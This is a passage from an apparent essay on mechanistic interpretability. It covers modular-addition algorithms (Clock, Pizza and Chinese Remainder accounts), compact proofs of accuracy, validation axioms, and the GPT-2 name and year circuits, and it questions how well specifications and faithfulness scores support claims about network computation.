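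1. The network looks up each input in a table that converts it into waves. The number *a* becomes cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here *w* = 2π*k*/*p* for some whole number *k*, called the frequency.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs by trigonometric identities: cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
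3. The output layer uses one more identity to give each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

Take *p* = 5, *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *k* = 1, so that *w* = 2π/5, or 72 degrees. The number 3 becomes the point at 216°, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 becomes the point at 288°, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The identities turn these into (−0.81, 0.59), the point at 144°. This is where 2 sits on the circle, and the scores agree:

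| Candidate answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(*w*(7 − *c*)) | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 candidates, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones, because the right answer scores 1 and two wrong answers always score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies, *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer eight places away from the right one scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35, so its total is much lower.

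Several measurements support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, a simple formula in the waves of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in each neuron's activity. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activity with the formula, the loss (the penalty that training reduces) rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change. The output layer reads the waves along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing these directions raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

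In another ablation, deleting everything in the scores except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the simplified network did better than the real one. Under a strict measure of faithfulness, that would count as a mismatch. Nanda and colleagues count it as support for their explanation because it suggests that the deleted part was only noise, but that conclusion requires knowing which answers are right.

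### What the specification does and doesn't explain

Knowing the task helps explain why the network uses waves. The remainder after dividing by *p* repeats every *p* numbers, and so does a wave that completes a whole number of cycles over *p* numbers. Such waves are therefore a natural way to represent remainders. The identities amount to a proof that an ideal version of the algorithm answers every question correctly. Someone who recorded the same activity without knowing the task would have a list of frequencies and would have to guess their purpose.

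The specification also defines error, which matters because the network got most questions wrong for much of its training. During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, it memorised the questions it had seen, reaching 100% accuracy on them while its accuracy on the rest stayed low. Over the next 8,000 passes, the waves gradually built up, with almost no visible improvement on unseen questions. Then the memorised answers faded, and accuracy on unseen questions rose sharply to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. A researcher who judged the network by its training loss halfway through would have thought it nearly perfect, even though most of its answers were wrong according to the specification.

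But the specification doesn't explain why the network ended up with waves, since a table of 12,769 memorised answers would satisfy it just as well. Nanda and colleagues attribute the waves to weight decay, a part of training that keeps shrinking the parameters. The wave algorithm needs smaller parameters than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it, and their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. This explanation relies on facts about training that the specification doesn't include.

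The account also does not depend on why a system should add modulo 113. The only reason is that the experimenters wanted it to. The case therefore supports the weak claim but gives little support to the middle claim, which demands a normative account. A defender of the middle claim could reply that the reason is too obvious to mention. That may be true, but then requiring a normative account adds nothing to the explanation in this case.

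### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that the same specification can lead to a different algorithm. They call Nanda's algorithm the Clock, because it adds angles the way one adds hours on a clock face. Their new one, the Pizza, averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle, and then doubles its angle. For 3 and 4 modulo 5, the average lies at 252°, halfway between 216° and 288°. Doubling gives 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, so the answer is again 2. However, the average lies only 0.81 of the way from the centre to the edge, and this distance multiplies every score:

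score(*c*) = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The right answer now scores 0.81 and the closest wrong answers 0.25. This gap shrinks as the inputs move apart on the circle, and for 0 and 2 the scores are 0.31 and 0.10. On a 12-hour clock face, the method fails for opposite numbers because 1 and 7 average to the centre, as do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Networks compensate by combining several circles that are weak on different inputs. With one circle, a Pizza network answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and with three it answered 91.4%.

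Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm in networks whose attention they had fixed to weight every position equally. When they isolated one circle in such a network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. A network with ordinary attention appeared to use the Clock algorithm. Both kinds of network answered every question correctly. Most of the networks they trained may use neither algorithm, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and at most 12% of the deeper ones, passed a test for arranging the numbers in circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which the team left for later study.

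Marr's framework allows many algorithms for one function, and we can't tell from a network's perfect score which one it uses. Later researchers have revised both accounts. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the Clock formula fits the complete output of a supposed Pizza network better than the Pizza formula does, explaining 98% of the variance against 86%. They attribute this to most neurons also responding weakly at double their main frequency, which boosts the right answer exactly where the Pizza algorithm is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed this double-frequency pattern but thought it contributed little to the final predictions.

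In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose that all these networks share one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Since 59 and 113 are prime, addition modulo either number can't be split into smaller problems this way. In the approximate version, each frequency picks out a set of answers that are roughly compatible with the inputs, and the network outputs the answer common to all the sets.

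The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if it picks *m* frequencies at random, the right answer will lead every rival by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, with probability at least ρ, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where *n* is the modulus. For an even chance of a 10% lead, four frequencies are enough when *n* is 113, and twelve when *n* is about a million. The numbers of frequencies they counted in trained networks grew in the same logarithmic way. This comes closer to a normative account than anything in the specification, because it shows why a small set of frequencies is good enough. It doesn't show that a small set is best. The largest possible lead requires every frequency, and some simple networks without a trainable input table do learn them all.

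In December 2025, the same group examined the input to the MLP neurons in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a Clock and a Pizza (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). In both networks, the points for all possible questions formed the same filled disc, the shape produced by adding the two circles' coordinates. A Clock would have produced a circle at that stage. The group found the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice."

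This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' formula for the final scores and with the waves they measured in the MLP's output, but it undermines the idea that attention multiplies the inputs' waves together before the MLP receives them. The use of waves seems fairly general. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, a 2026 paper, reports periodic features and trigonometric identities even in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

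Whether these networks use one algorithm or several depends partly on how finely one describes an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. On that view, the Clock and the Pizza could be two versions of one method. Checking the networks against the specification can't settle the question, because they all give the right answers.

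### Proving that a network is accurate

The strictest way to judge an explanation against a specification is to use it in a proof. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it answers at least, say, 95% of questions correctly, without running it on every question. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method. The researcher writes a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its parameters, and proves that the bound always holds. The explanation is then judged by how close the bound is to the true accuracy and how little computation the program needs. Computation has to count because running the network on every possible input gives a perfect bound without any understanding of how the network works.

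Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Their algorithm is simple. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to into the output, so the largest number dominates. The team wrote 102 proof strategies, which relied on this account to different degrees:

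| Basis of the proof | Proven accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Separating the network's pathways | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Using the account of the algorithm | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof saves so much work because of a mathematical property of attention. If the network is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from them. The shorter proofs avoid even that checking, but they have to use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so small gaps add up quickly. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately, the proof guaranteed nothing because the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one.

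The last two rows of the table also show a weakness of the method. Both proofs use the same broad account of the network and take about the same time, but one guarantees twice as much accuracy because it uses a better way to bound a sum. The score therefore depends on the prover's ingenuity as well as the quality of the explanation. Although a high bound from a short proof is strong evidence for an explanation, a low bound may only mean that nobody has found a better proof.

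### Gaps that the proofs exposed

By 2023 many people considered modular addition solved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) described Nanda's algorithm as "completely understandable", and Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* still gives it the site's highest rating, as an example of full understanding with every weight matrix explained. Yip and colleagues disagree, pointing out that the earlier teams had described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how it turned one into the other. Those teams checked their description by running the MLP on every possible input, which counts as no explanation by the standard of compact proofs.

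Yip and colleagues filled this gap for Pizza networks. The MLP has to double an angle, and its neurons can only pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Each neuron responds most strongly at a particular angle φ, and these angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. One can therefore think of each neuron as a thin rectangle under a curve, and of their sum as an estimate of the area. For frequency *k*, with *k* now standing for the angle per unit, the exact area is:

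∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The integral runs over a full circle, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is the wave score the network needs, so a layer with enough neurons computes it almost exactly.

This explanation gave the first useful guarantee for the MLP that didn't require trying every input. The guarantee limits the error in the area but doesn't directly limit the network's accuracy. It was also loose: in the main network, the upper bound Yip and colleagues could prove on the relative error was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel out.

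The results for other group operations were more damaging to earlier work. A group is a set of things that one can combine and undo in a consistent way, such as the numbers under addition modulo *p*. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must find the single one that has the same effect as doing both in succession. Earlier work had given two conflicting explanations of how networks do this. *A Toy Model of Universality* argued that the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that neurons respond to cosets, which are families of rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

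Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. Each neuron's parameters come from a small set of vectors, and every rearrangement only swaps these vectors among themselves, much as turning a tetrahedron swaps its corners. This symmetry makes a short proof possible. The researcher first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry, this network scores the right answer above the others by the same margin on every question, so a single run is enough to measure the margin. The researcher then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than the possible deviation, the real network must be right.

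Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all of which were perfectly accurate. The proof based on cosets gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. The proof based on the new account guaranteed 50.4% on average and took about a third as long as checking every question. Its guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks departed from the new account, for instance by lacking some of the neurons it requires. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

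The failed proofs provided information that ablation had not. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with interventions on the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, the results also appeared to support it. Wu and colleagues do not treat the 0% as a refutation, because the coset account does describe real features of the neurons and their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

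Only half of Wu's proof uses the specification. The first half shows that the idealised network prefers the right answers, which requires knowing what they are. The second half compares the real network with the idealised one to calculate how far the real one could stray. This tests whether the explanation describes the network, and it can be done without specifying any task.

### Testing agreement with the network instead

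Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, do exactly that. They treat an interpretation as a program that people can read, with one step for each stage of the network. The researcher also supplies translations between the network's activity and the program's symbols, in both directions. A valid interpretation must then satisfy four axioms on all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

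- After each stage, the program's result so far matches the network's translated activity.
- Each step of the program, when it starts from the network's own translated activity, gives the same result as the corresponding stage of the network.
- Replacing all the stages up to some point with the program's steps leaves the network's output unchanged.
- Replacing any single stage with the program's step also leaves the output unchanged.

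The axioms about whole sequences matter because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps agrees with the network on 95% of inputs, the whole program could in the worst case agree on only half. Palumbo and colleagues note that Nanda's paper checked individual components but presented no evidence about sequences. They ran those tests and report that the modular-addition account satisfies their axioms. Their result concerns the algorithm at the level of whole layers, so it's compatible with Yip's complaint that nobody had explained the inside of the MLP.

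No axiom refers to the right answer, and the test inputs need no labels. Suppose a network always gave an answer one too high, so that it returned 3 for 3 + 4 modulo 5. An interpretation on which it computes (*a* + *b* + 1) mod 5 could satisfy all four axioms, while no proof could show that the network's accuracy was above zero. But a researcher could change the standard in the proof from (*a* + *b*) mod 5 to (*a* + *b* + 1) mod 5, and the proof might then work. Proofs of this kind need a precisely defined function, but it doesn't have to be the right one to compute. That again favours the weak claim over the middle one.

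The other network that Palumbo and colleagues studied shows the risk of inferring a network's algorithm from the best known solution to its task. They trained it to decide whether a logical formula with at most five variables can be true, using a type of formula (2-SAT) for which computer scientists have efficient methods. It was 99.76% accurate, but it seems to try the possible combinations of true and false, of which there are at most 32, rather than use an efficient method. This would be impractical with hundreds of variables, but it works well at this size.

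### Tasks that nobody can write down

These successes depended on tasks with only a few thousand or a few million possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens, too many for researchers to check a language model on all of them. A short proof would therefore be far more valuable for a language model, but also far harder to find. Gross and colleagues studied networks with a single layer and no MLP, and they suspect that the problem of accumulating errors will persist in larger networks.

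Besides size, another obstacle is that the proof needs a formal definition of success. A language model's training loss is one such definition, because it is a formula. Gross and colleagues say that extending their method from accuracy to this kind of loss would take little work. The guarantee would then cover how well the model predicts text, which is the training objective and not the intended task, for which nobody has a formula.

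*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also tries to avoid writing down the algorithm. It cites a proof that a single network can fit many algorithms, and it tests whether two networks work in the same way by comparing their internal representations. To calibrate the test, the researchers wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list, and others look for duplicates. They built 100 networks from each program, all at least 96% accurate, and the comparison could tell the programs apart. They then applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. When GPT-2 predicts a full stop or a closing bracket, its representations resemble those it uses to identify parts of speech more closely than they do when it predicts tokens in general. This is a clue about the mechanism, but because the comparison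 doesn't use an account of correct prediction, it can't show whether any particular prediction is a mistake.

A partial specification may be more realistic. One can't define every good answer from a chatbot, but one can define some bad ones, such as any answer that contains a certain password. The method of Gross and colleagues applies to any aspect of performance with a formal definition, so in principle a researcher could try to prove that a model rarely reveals the password. In most work on language models, researchers have similarly chosen one narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and specified the correct answers only for that.

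## Name and year prediction in GPT-2: circuits for tasks the researchers defined

Completing a sentence with the right person's name and completing a date with a possible year are two of these narrow behaviours that have become standard examples in circuit research. Researchers found both circuits in GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the work on the name circuit among the studies that extended circuit research to language models. GPT-2 learned to predict text in general and was not trained specifically for either task. For each task, the researchers chose a behaviour, wrote sentences to elicit it and decided which answers to count as right.

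### Mary or John?

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. For example, it should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call the task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

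The researchers measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns its scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

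According to Wang and colleagues, the model does this in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Different attention heads carry out the steps. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and signal that this name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) bring that signal to the end of the sentence, where it causes name-mover heads to attend to the other name instead of "John" and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a part's effect only along chosen routes through the network.

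The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. One class, the negative name movers, lowers the score of the right name, which makes little sense if the circuit's purpose is to name the recipient. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since the training objective heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The researchers tested the circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with its average on sentences that contain three different names, so that no name repeats. The circuit alone then had a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

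The completeness test checks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. Removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should leave the two performing alike. They did when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or a class at a time. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two scores, almost as large as the full model's original score.

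The minimality test checks whether the circuit includes anything it doesn't need. Wang and colleagues tested whether removing each head made a difference, if necessary after removing others that could do the same job. Every head accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference.

These extra tests are necessary because the model has backup heads, and a circuit can be faithful without including them. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They also built a smaller circuit without these backup heads or the negative name movers. It was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, coming within 0.1 of the full model's score, but it was less complete and did much worse when they removed heads at random or by class.

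### A year after 1732

In the other study, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model has to supply the last two digits, and any ending from 33 to 99 counts as right. Hanna and colleagues scored it by the probability it gives to right endings minus the probability it gives to wrong ones:

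score = *P*(ending > 32) − *P*(ending ≤ 32)

The score can range from −100% to 100%. Across 10,000 sentences with different nouns and years, GPT-2 averaged 81.7%, and its most probable ending was always right.

The circuit consists of seven attention heads and the last four MLP blocks. The heads attend to the "32" and copy it to the end of the sentence. The MLPs then raise the scores of later years. No single neuron can make the comparison, because a neuron only scales a fixed pattern of scores up or down, and the right pattern depends on the starting year. But the ten most important neurons in one MLP together roughly compute "greater than".

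To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed most of the network a sentence whose first year ended in 01, which should push it towards any ending above 01. Only the connections in the circuit received the true year. The score was 72.7%, roughly nine-tenths of the original. When they did the reverse, giving the true year to everything except the circuit, the score fell to −36.6%. They also tried other circuits of similar size, in place of separate tests for completeness and minimality. Every circuit that broke the path from the attention heads through the MLPs to the output did very badly.

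### Do the circuits meet the requirements for a computational claim?

Mechanistic Validity requires a specification, a normative account and an error analysis for computational claims. It classifies the greater-than claim as computational, but most published work on the name task as algorithmic work described in computational language.

The specification for the year task is easy to write as a table that lists the larger endings for each starting year, but it covers only part of what GPT-2 does. The model's probabilities drop for endings more than 15 or 20 years after the start, which Hanna and colleagues think reflects how long wars and pilgrimages usually last. Under the specification, 1733 and 1799 are equally good answers when both are later than the start, but they aren't equally good predictions of text. An ideal predictor would estimate the whole distribution of lengths, which implies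 that the end is later than the start.

In its normative account, Mechanistic Validity argues that English constrains the order of years in phrases of the form "from X to Y". It says a model should respect this constraint because the wrong order would be an improbable continuation in a wide range of texts.

The part about improbable continuations only restates the training objective, since ignoring any regularity makes a model give too little probability to the text that actually follows. The same argument would justify GPT-4 in answering "30" for a list of 29 letters, because 30 appears more often in print. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) makes a related complaint about research on human language processing, which often uses surprisal, −log *p* of a word, to measure difficulty. It argues that surprisal taken from a language model does not easily fit into Marr's computational level, which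 requires an explanation of "why".

The part about the order of years does add something when traced to its source. Years come in this order in English because events end after they begin. That is a fact about the world, like Marr's assumption that surfaces are mostly smooth, and it doesn't depend on any language model. It also has testable consequences. Because it concerns time rather than rising numbers, the right answer should be an earlier year when a sentence gives the year an event ended and leaves the year it began to be predicted.

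Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", which should be completed with an ending below 32. GPT-2 still predicted larger endings, using the same circuit. It made the same mistake when a war lasted from a year in the 700s BC to "the year 7", although that sentence has the "from X to Y" form that Mechanistic Validity's argument relies on. In other cases, GPT-2 didn't use the circuit when it should have. Given a sentence saying that 1732 is smaller than a number starting with 17, it repeated the 32.

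These results contradict the site's error analysis, which reports accurate answers on all 11 sentence frames and failures only at the boundary, where the problem is ambiguous. A war clearly starts before it ends, so ambiguity doesn't explain these errors. The site also says the tests cover years from 1000 to 2000, but Hanna and colleagues left out the years that GPT-2 stores as single tokens, including those of the twentieth century. Under the site's rule, errors unrelated to the structure of the problem limit a claim to an algorithmic rating at best, so the greater-than claim should not be rated computational.

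The rating could be defended in two ways, but both have drawbacks. One is to limit the specification to AD dates in the original template. This excludes the errors, but also most of what made the argument about English interesting. The other is to argue that predicting a later year is the best solution available to a small model with limited capacity, because rising years are so common in print. GPT-2 does seem to have this tendency. When Hanna and colleagues gave it short lists of years in random order, it mostly continued with larger ones, and the preference disappeared only when the lists contained about 20 years. Supporting this argument would require counting how often years rise and fall in the training text. The argument would also justify a different function, "expect a larger number", in place of "the end comes after the beginning".

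### Is the name task a real part of language?

Mechanistic Validity objects that no one has shown the name task to be a separate problem. The broader problem is coreference, working out which words refer to the same person or thing, and naming the recipient might be just one part of it that researchers find convenient.

"Mary" isn't the only right answer in English, since John could give the drink to a stranger, a dog or his sister, and all of them would be indirect objects. GPT-2 gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. "Mary" becomes the one correct answer because Wang and colleagues compare just two tokens, the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) acknowledges the practical appeal of a single-token answer, which makes success easy to score.

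Mary is still a better answer than John because people rarely give things to themselves. But this doesn't show that a language model should have separate machinery for choosing between the two names.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) observe that circuit researchers represent a task by a dataset instead of formally specifying it. To test how far such circuits extend, they wrote variants of several tasks that kept the relation between input and correct answer but changed the wording, for instance from active to passive or from two people to three. They then found a circuit for each variant and tried it on a related one. In GPT-2 Small, they compared seven pairs of variants of the name task. In six pairs, one variant's circuit worked on the other variant but not the reverse, and in the seventh, neither circuit worked on the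 other variant. Across all tasks and three models, circuits worked both ways in only 43 of 136 pairs. For the task of completing a repeated sequence, however, they worked both ways in every pair.

Rai and colleagues also deliberately mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object was in which box. In Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the boxes task, and the circuit for boxes had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The usual methods would therefore have produced a faithful circuit if someone had defined the mixture as a task, so high faithfulness is no evidence that a set of prompts forms a single problem.

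This means that the circuit can't supply the missing argument, and Mechanistic Validity is right to withhold the computational label. It doesn't prove that naming the recipient is an artificial task, because a model could solve one natural problem in several ways. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, another page of the site, describes how researchers usually end up applying the label. They find some heads that matter, name them after what they seem to do ("name movers") and soon write that the model "computes indirect object identification", though each step needs its own evidence.

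The site is less consistent about whether the evidence supports even an algorithmic claim. Its *Case Study* of the name circuit describes "detect, inhibit, copy" as an algorithmic claim that fits the evidence. But the grid of experiments and claims on the same page shows no valid evidence for an algorithmic claim. Ablation doesn't count as evidence for one, and the grid has no entry for causal abstraction, which tests whether interventions on an algorithm match interventions on the network.

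### Sentences on which the published steps should fail

Wang and colleagues describe the right answer to the name task in two ways. In their introduction, it is the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, while in the three steps it is the name that isn't repeated. These descriptions agree on every sentence in the original set, because John is always both the subject and the only person mentioned twice. But if one inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink, Mary is still the name that isn't the subject, but both names are now repeated, so the steps remove both and leave nothing to output.

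Wang and colleagues noticed this and tried similar sentences on GPT-2. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. The rate was only 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead, so the added length didn't cause the increase. They ran this test only on the full model.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit as well. They wrote 200 sentences for each version, mentioning Mary once, twice or three times. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's:

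| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model got worse but still favoured Mary, by odds of about 8 to 1 when the sentence mentioned her twice. The circuit should have failed completely if it followed the published steps, but it was almost always right and did better than the full model.

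Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit, which is to average out every connection outside it. The published circuit connects the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but has no such connection for a second "Mary", because the original sentences never repeated that name. In the isolated circuit, these heads therefore detect only John's repetition, and the later heads suppress John every time. In the full model, by contrast, one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to both repeated names.

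When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits again using the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads. The original circuit had 110 connections, and they had to add 10 for each extra mention of Mary. With these, faithfulness was 0.77 for two mentions and 0.78 for three. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair as a description of the heads, but the model doesn't follow the published steps on these sentences. It suppresses both names to some extent instead of deleting every repeated one, and does better when Mary's name comes before John's. One early head attends mostly to whichever name came first, which may help determine which name the model predicts, but they left a detailed study of that for later.

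### Would a specification have exposed the problem?

A specification written in advance would have exposed some of this. Wang and colleagues already had a definition of the right answer that works for the new sentences, but they had not stated a domain. If they had specified "any sentence with two names, each occurring any number of times", a reader could have found the gap with pencil and paper, since the three steps give no answer when both names repeat.

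But that exercise would only have shown that the steps don't solve the task. Researchers needed an experiment to show that GPT-2 mostly does solve it. The specification also wouldn't have revealed the flaw in how researchers isolate circuits, because the isolated circuit gets almost every answer right on the new test. The flaw became visible when Nainani and colleagues compared the circuit with the full model and got a ratio far above 1.

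Testing on more sentences was not enough by itself either, because the result depends on what varies between them. Thousands of sentences with new names and shops would have revealed no problem. Wang and colleagues and Nainani and colleagues both varied the repetition of names because they knew the proposed steps depended on it.

A normative account could have led them to the same idea. If Mary is the better answer because people rarely give things to themselves, then the answer should depend on who is giving, not on how often the text mentions anyone. Researchers can use this kind of argument to identify features of a prompt that should make no difference, and those are good features to vary. Both teams managed without a normative account, but this is a more practical reason to want one than any that came from the modular-addition networks.

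### Judging a circuit by the network

Many practitioners would object to judging circuits by correct answers. They would say that a circuit is supposed to explain a particular network, including its mistakes, so it should be tested for faithfulness to that network. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scoring a circuit by whether it gives the same answer as the model, correct or not. Hanna and colleagues similarly advise that a model should at least behave consistently on a task, even if not exactly correctly.

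The reply is right about the goal. If GPT-2 predicts that a war can end before it starts, an explanation of GPT-2 should reproduce that. But the usual measurements don't fully meet this goal. The logit difference subtracts the score of the wrong name from the score of the right one, so someone has to decide which name is right before measuring anything. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that researchers usually define a task's "behaviour" by how such a task-specific score changes between two inputs. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, also uses the logit difference by default in its experiments.

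These scores depend on a specification of the right answer, but not on a reason for choosing it. If we called John the right answer in every sentence, all the logit differences would change sign, and the ratio of the circuit's logit difference to the model's would stay the same. The metric needs a rule that sorts the two names consistently across sentences, but it works equally well whether or not anyone thinks the rule picks the better answer.

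Averaging can also hide differences between a circuit and the model. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3.6 on 99 sentences and −0.4 on one sentence, which it gets wrong, for an average of 3.56. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.56 on all 100 sentences has a perfect faithfulness of 1, although it doesn't reproduce the mistake.

Researchers can avoid naming a right answer by using KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness this way and reports accuracy and the probability of the correct token separately. Hanna and colleagues warn that KL divergence is harder to interpret and less focused on the task of interest. Researchers who use it also still have to choose the prompts.

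### What a high score licenses

Several papers from 2026 examine how much researchers can conclude from a high faithfulness score. The score depends heavily on what researchers use to replace the activity of the parts they remove. For the published name circuit, Zhang and colleagues obtained a score of 0.956 when they substituted average activity and 0.644 when they substituted activity from another sentence.

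Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the score at least ranks the better of two circuits higher. They compared pairs of equal size on four tasks, including name and year prediction, and used new prompts to check how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour. Among circuits found by four automated methods, the faithfulness score based on KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. For edited versions of the greater-than circuit, the rate was 4.4% when they replaced the removed signals with signals from other prompts, but 53.4% when they used zeros. In those mistaken cases, the higher-ranked circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

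They explain that removing the rest of the network changes the inputs to the circuit, so a circuit can score well by suiting the artificial conditions. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 persistent mistakes reversed. The circuit that had no access to the second "Mary" is another example of this problem. "Worse" has a limited meaning here, because Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour with the rest of the network replaced, though in one fixed way. They also counted matching answers, while the score compared whole sets of probabilities. The two measures could be expected to disagree sometimes, but hardly in half of all pairs.

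The model may also not rely on a circuit that reproduces its behaviour. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that faithfulness shows how much performance a circuit can support, but other parts of the model may compensate when the circuit is removed. It therefore also measures how much damage removal causes and whether the damage spreads to other tasks. Two quite different circuits can both be faithful, a possibility that *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines formally. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that passing its own statistical test would not show that a set of heads is minimal or unique, or that the researchers' interpretation of the response is correct.

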